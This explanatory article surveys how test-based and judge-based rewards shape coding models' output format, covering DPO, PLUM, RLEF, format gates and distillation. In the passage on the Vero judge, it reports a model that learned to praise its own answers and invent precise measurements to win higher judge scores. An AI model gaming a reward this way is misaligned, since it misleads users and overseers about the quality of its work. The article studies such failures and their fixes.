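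Both teams also tried fine-tuning on the passing answers alone, which often made the models worse. None of the three models in the study by Miao and colleagues improved on HumanEval this way, and four of the six PLUM models had lower averages across four tests. Much of what a model learns from preference training seems to come from the rejected answers. If so, a model won't learn to leave out prose unless some rejected answers contain prose that the preferred ones lack.

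Miao and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because the usual test-based rewards are coarse. A common scoring rule from the CodeRL project gives 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. Code with one syntax error therefore gets the same score as code with many. Their labels also record only whether an answer passed or failed, but they argue that DPO learns finer distinctions from many comparisons.

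One of their examples casts some doubt on this. Two failing functions get the same reward under the CodeRL rule, but the reward implied by the DPO-trained model, which depends on how much more likely training has made each answer, is 0.74 higher for the first. Both functions return `True` for zero and the last digit of any other number, though the first does it in one line. The difference in the finer reward therefore can't reflect correctness and must reflect how the code is written. Training on test results can evidently still teach a preference for one style over another.

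### Learning from failed attempts

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Meta used PPO to train Llama 3.1 models on contest problems, with up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the harness showed the model which public tests had failed and how. Once an attempt passed the public tests or the attempts ran out, the model received a reward of 1 if its last solution passed every test, including hidden ones, and −1 otherwise. Each attempt without valid code carried a penalty of 0.2. The hidden tests kept the model from earning the reward of 1 by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

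This table gives the main results for all three methods, as percentages of problems solved:

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM with KTO | CodeQwen1.5 7B | HumanEval | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| PLUM with KTO | MagiCoder-DS | LiveCodeBench | 14.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO on test results | CodeQwen1.5 7B | HumanEval | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| DPO on test results | CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | HumanEval | 39.0 | 42.7 |
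| RLEF | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeContests, three attempts | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| RLEF | Llama 3.1 70B | CodeContests, three attempts | 27.5 | 40.1 |

The gains from RLEF carried over to HumanEval+, where the smaller model's score with feedback rose from 63.9% to 69.5% as it became better at repairing programs. But its solve rate on the contest problems fell from 11.8% to 9.7% when it had three independent attempts and no feedback.

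### What the harness does with prose

Tests can clearly teach a model to write better code. Whether they also teach it to return only code depends on what the harness does before running an answer, and the three studies differ:

- Miao and colleagues extract the code first, so prose around it makes no difference to the label.
- PLUM discards answers that can't run before it labels the rest. The paper doesn't describe how the harness separates code from text. If it removes prose first, prose costs nothing. If it doesn't, the answer disappears from the data, and the model never trains on it as a bad example.
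- RLEF's contest prompts ask for code inside a fence and add, "Use the backticks for your code only." The model therefore practises fenced code, not bare code, and a sentence outside the fence breaks no instruction.

For HumanEval+, Gehring and colleagues also began each of the model's replies with the function's signature and docstring, which left the model little room to add an introduction. A developer can do the same with a deployed model if the software allows it. The model can still add an explanation after the code.

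Zhang and colleagues tested a version of PLUM in which unrunnable answers were the only rejected examples. It did worse than ordinary PLUM in most cases and sometimes worse than no training. This is a good reason to leave such answers out when the goal is correct code. The study reported only pass rates, so it doesn't show whether these answers could help teach format.

To compare these rewards, suppose the prompt asks for only the code. A judge gives 2 points for correct code and 1 for wrong code, plus half a point for an explanation. Tests give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the last column, a program first checks the format and replaces the judge's score with 0 if there is any text around the code.

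| | Judge alone | Tests after extraction | Tests on the raw answer | Judge with format gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bare | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, explained | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, bare | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, explained | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare answers after training, from 95% | 11% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Bare answers after training, from 5% | 0.04% | 5% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

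The last two rows use the earlier formula for ideal training, with β = 0.1 and a starting model whose code is assumed to be correct 70% of the time, with or without an explanation.

Testing code after extracting it from the answer doesn't change the share of bare answers, so it wouldn't have caused the collapse at Tencent and couldn't have repaired it. The claim that it wouldn't have caused the collapse assumes that bare and explained answers are equally likely to be correct. If a model does better when it works through a problem in prose before writing the code, its explained answers will pass more often, and the tests will indirectly reward explanation.

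Basing the reward on running the raw answer should fix the format, but the reward may be too rare to learn from. A model that returns bare code 5% of the time and is right 70% of the time passes only 3.5% of the time. If it writes eight answers to each prompt, as in the *RLAR* study, all eight will fail for about 75% of prompts, and the model will learn nothing from those under GRPO. The CodeRL rule, if applied to raw answers, would penalize a correct function surrounded by prose (−1) more than a bare function with a bug (−0.3).

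A developer could run each answer twice, once as written and once with only the code extracted, and add the two test scores. Correct bare code would score 2, correct code with prose 1, and wrong code 0, so the model could improve its programming while it learned the format. The developer should use the raw score only on prompts that ask for bare code, or the model will also stop explaining when someone wants an explanation. Banning explanatory comments would need a separate check.

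### Combining a judge with format checks

Many coding requests come without tests, and developers also want to train on prompts unrelated to code. Several methods therefore keep a judge and add checks for whatever a program can verify. Wang and colleagues survey this work in *FMBench*. They report that ReFF, which bases its reward on programs that validate an answer's format, made models follow formats much better without lowering the quality of the content. VerIF combines rule-based checks with checks by a language model. RLCF turns instructions into checklists and rewards the model for satisfying them. Checklists also made judges more accurate in *IF-RewardBench*.

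Wang and colleagues also trained models with a reward that weighted content and structure equally. The structure reward was the benchmark's own summary-based score, which would barely change if a code fence were missing. They found a trade-off between the two goals, and one of the larger models did best on both. Adding a "format" term to the reward doesn't protect runnable code unless the term measures something that affects whether the code runs.

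Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) use more exact checks in *Vero*, a training recipe for models that answer questions about images. The recipe uses ten kinds of reward, depending on the task. For instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword, a program calculates the share of constraints the answer meets. For open-ended requests, the language model Qwen3-32B scores the answer from 1 to 10. One training dataset uses both methods.

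The way the two scores are combined matters a lot. Suppose a reward gives them equal weight, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a prompt has five checkable instructions, including "return only the code". Adding an explanation breaks one of the five, so the check falls from 1 to 0.8 and the total reward falls by 0.1. The explanation offsets that loss if it raises the judge's score by 0.2, or about two points out of ten. With ten instructions, one point is enough. The check lowers the reward for disobeying the instruction, but a judge that gives higher scores to answers with explanations can still make up the difference.

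A gate avoids this trade-off. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) used one to train an AI judge, as they describe in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a technical report from Gnani.AI, a company that builds models for Indian languages. They limited the reward for a readable verdict to between −6 and 4 and gave −8 to any verdict that the software couldn't read, so even the worst readable verdict scored higher than every unreadable one. The same method would work for code. Any answer with text around the program would score below every answer containing only the program, however highly the judge rated it.

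Training only on tasks with checkable answers can make a model worse at other tasks. Sarch and colleagues trained one version of their model only on the five categories of task with answers that a program can check. Its average on tests of captioning and instruction-following fell from 64.8 to 26.8, because it had started giving terse answers to everything. Better formatting guidance in the system prompt brought the score back up to 47.7. It rose to 70.6, above where it had started, only when they added open-ended prompts scored by the judge. This failure is the opposite of what happened at Tencent. A model trained only on checkable tasks might do well on a prompt that asks for bare code and badly with a beginner who wants to know how the code works.

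### Stricter instructions for the judge

The judge in *Vero* caused a separate problem in early runs, when the model began to praise its own answers. One answer ended with "This satisfies all requirements", and another claimed to document every distinguishable detail of an image. The model also invented precise measurements, such as a 15-pixel gap between two fields in a screenshot. These additions didn't help the reader, but they made the answers look thorough to the judge.

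Sarch and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that any self-evaluating statement meant an automatic score of 1. They report that the stricter instructions were enough to stop the problem, but don't give its frequency before and after. The change probably worked because the rule had no exceptions and the statements were easy to recognise.

A judge for code could have a similar rule that gives a score of 1 when the prompt asks for only code and the answer contains anything else. But the judge might miss some violations, and a parser can detect them more reliably and with less compute. A rule like this would be more useful for instructions that a parser can't check, such as a request to keep the explanation short.

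Another approach is to remove the bias from the reward model. This is hard because training against some biases can strengthen another, as *From Lists to Emojis* found.

But in the same study, a few pairs that differed only in format had a large effect. A developer could add pairs that show the same code with and without an explanation, and label the version without one as better if the prompt forbids explanation and the version with one as better if the prompt asks for it. The reward model would then have to use the prompt to predict the label.

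PLUM suggests taking such pairs from the model's own answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rejected answers with correct programs they had deliberately broken, all four models they tested performed worse than before training. Artificially added prose might do less harm than artificially added bugs, but a model that has started to explain its code already produces plenty of real examples.

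### A strong judge that still changed the format

In the Gnani.AI report, Raj and colleagues trained a model against a judge that was unusually good at ignoring style. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size. The gap widened to 86.4 against 77.4 on the hardest part, where the worse answer is better written.

The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare each answer with its neighbours. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancelled any bias toward either position.

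The model improved by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But it lost between 24 and 38 points on four tests that ask for a short answer from a passage. The earlier version had returned just the answer, while the model trained with the judge put the answer in a sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Its responses still contained the right words about as often as before.

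The scores fell because these tests measure overlap with the expected answer. If the expected answer has three tokens and the model returns those three plus 12 others, the reply contains every expected token, but those tokens make up only a fifth of it. The F1 score, which combines the two proportions, is 0.33, compared with 1 for the three tokens alone.

This resembles the Tencent result more closely than the mathematics example in *RLAR* does, because here the model added conversational text to an otherwise correct answer. Raj and colleagues describe this as a conversational habit that had spread to tasks calling for a brief answer. The rise on LiveCodeBench shows that the model's code improved, but not whether the model had added prose around it.

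The episode also shows the limits of choosing a judge by its benchmark score. RM-Bench tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers when the worse one has the more appealing style. A judge can do that very well and still score a full sentence slightly higher than a bare answer.

### Two repairs that failed

Raj and colleagues also had trouble controlling how long their model reasoned before answering. The judge received only the answer, so its score did nothing to keep the reasoning at a sensible length. They first tried a bonus for the shortest reasoning, but the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose. They then penalized reasoning that was shorter or longer than a target length, but this still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They finally succeeded with a penalty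 that applied only above a generous limit.

A developer who wants to limit explanations in code answers might give a bonus for short answers, but that would also reward leaving out error handling or useful comments. A penalty that applies only to text outside the code, and only when the prompt forbids such text, would not affect the program itself.

The second repair was to mix verifiers back in. The judge scored 70% of the prompts, and programs scored the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A program can only mark an answer right or wrong, and the training software discards any group of 16 answers that all get the same mark. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, this happens with probability:

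p^16 + (1 − p)^16

That is about 0.3% at p = 70% and 44% at p = 95%. The model almost always or almost never answered around 40% of the questions correctly, and the software discarded between 35% and 49% of the verifier groups. It never discarded a judge group, because the judge always had to rank one answer above the other. The mixture that actually trained the model was therefore closer to 80:20. Replacing the discarded groups also more than doubled the time each step took, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps.

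They recommend choosing questions of medium difficulty and measuring how much each source of reward contributes after filtering. That would fix the proportions but probably not the format, because a program that checks a mathematical result or a multiple-choice option would not penalise a sentence around a short answer from a passage. For code, the same filtering would be most damaging when a model has already stopped returning bare code, because every raw answer would fail and the software would discard the groups that could have taught the format.

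### Restoring the old format

The most successful repair was a technique called distillation. Raj and colleagues used the version of the model from before the judge training as a teacher. The newer model wrote answers, and at each position the teacher supplied probabilities for its 64 most likely next tokens. Training moved the newer model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This acts like a KL penalty towards the earlier model, but with no reward pushing the newer model away from it.

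It recovered 81% of the losses across the six tests where scores had fallen. On the four short-answer tests, it recovered between 74% and 99%. The model also kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. Averaging the weights of the two models took less compute but recovered only 41% of the short-answer losses.

The training prompts for this repair were all mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no short-answer tasks or code. The old behaviour therefore returned without training on the tasks where it had disappeared. Training with the teacher also reversed some improvements. The IFEval score fell by 2.6 points, and the score for grade-school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8.

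The same method might have worked at Tencent, where the starting model still returned bare code when asked. Li and colleagues could have used that model as the teacher and then checked both the strict score and the human preferences. Removing the prose would probably have removed some of the preference gain, but nobody has measured how much.

### What verifiers can't check

A verifier checks only the requirements its developer built into it. Raj and colleagues trained Gnani.AI's released model with verifiable rewards and no judge, and it improved in mathematics, science and instruction-following. But none of the rewards required the model to answer in the language of the request. On short-answer questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read the passages, because its answers in the right script were correct about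 twice as often as before, though these may have been the easier questions.

Unit tests for code have the same limitation. They miss some bugs, and they can't show whether a function's comments are accurate, whether another programmer could maintain it, or whether the person wanted an explanation when the prompt doesn't mention format. Developers still need human or AI judgement for these questions, so they still risk training the model to apply a judge's preferences to prompts where those preferences do harm.

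Training that fixes one problem can also create another. In a separate version of the model, Raj and colleagues added a reward for using the right language, along with several other changes, and its scores in Indian languages rose sharply. But one training task always returned a result after each tool call, and the model learned to make only one call at a time. On a test that required several calls in the same message, its score fell from 69.5 to 0.5. In 95 of the 96 cases the researchers examined, it made the missing call on its next turn, too late for software that needed the calls together.
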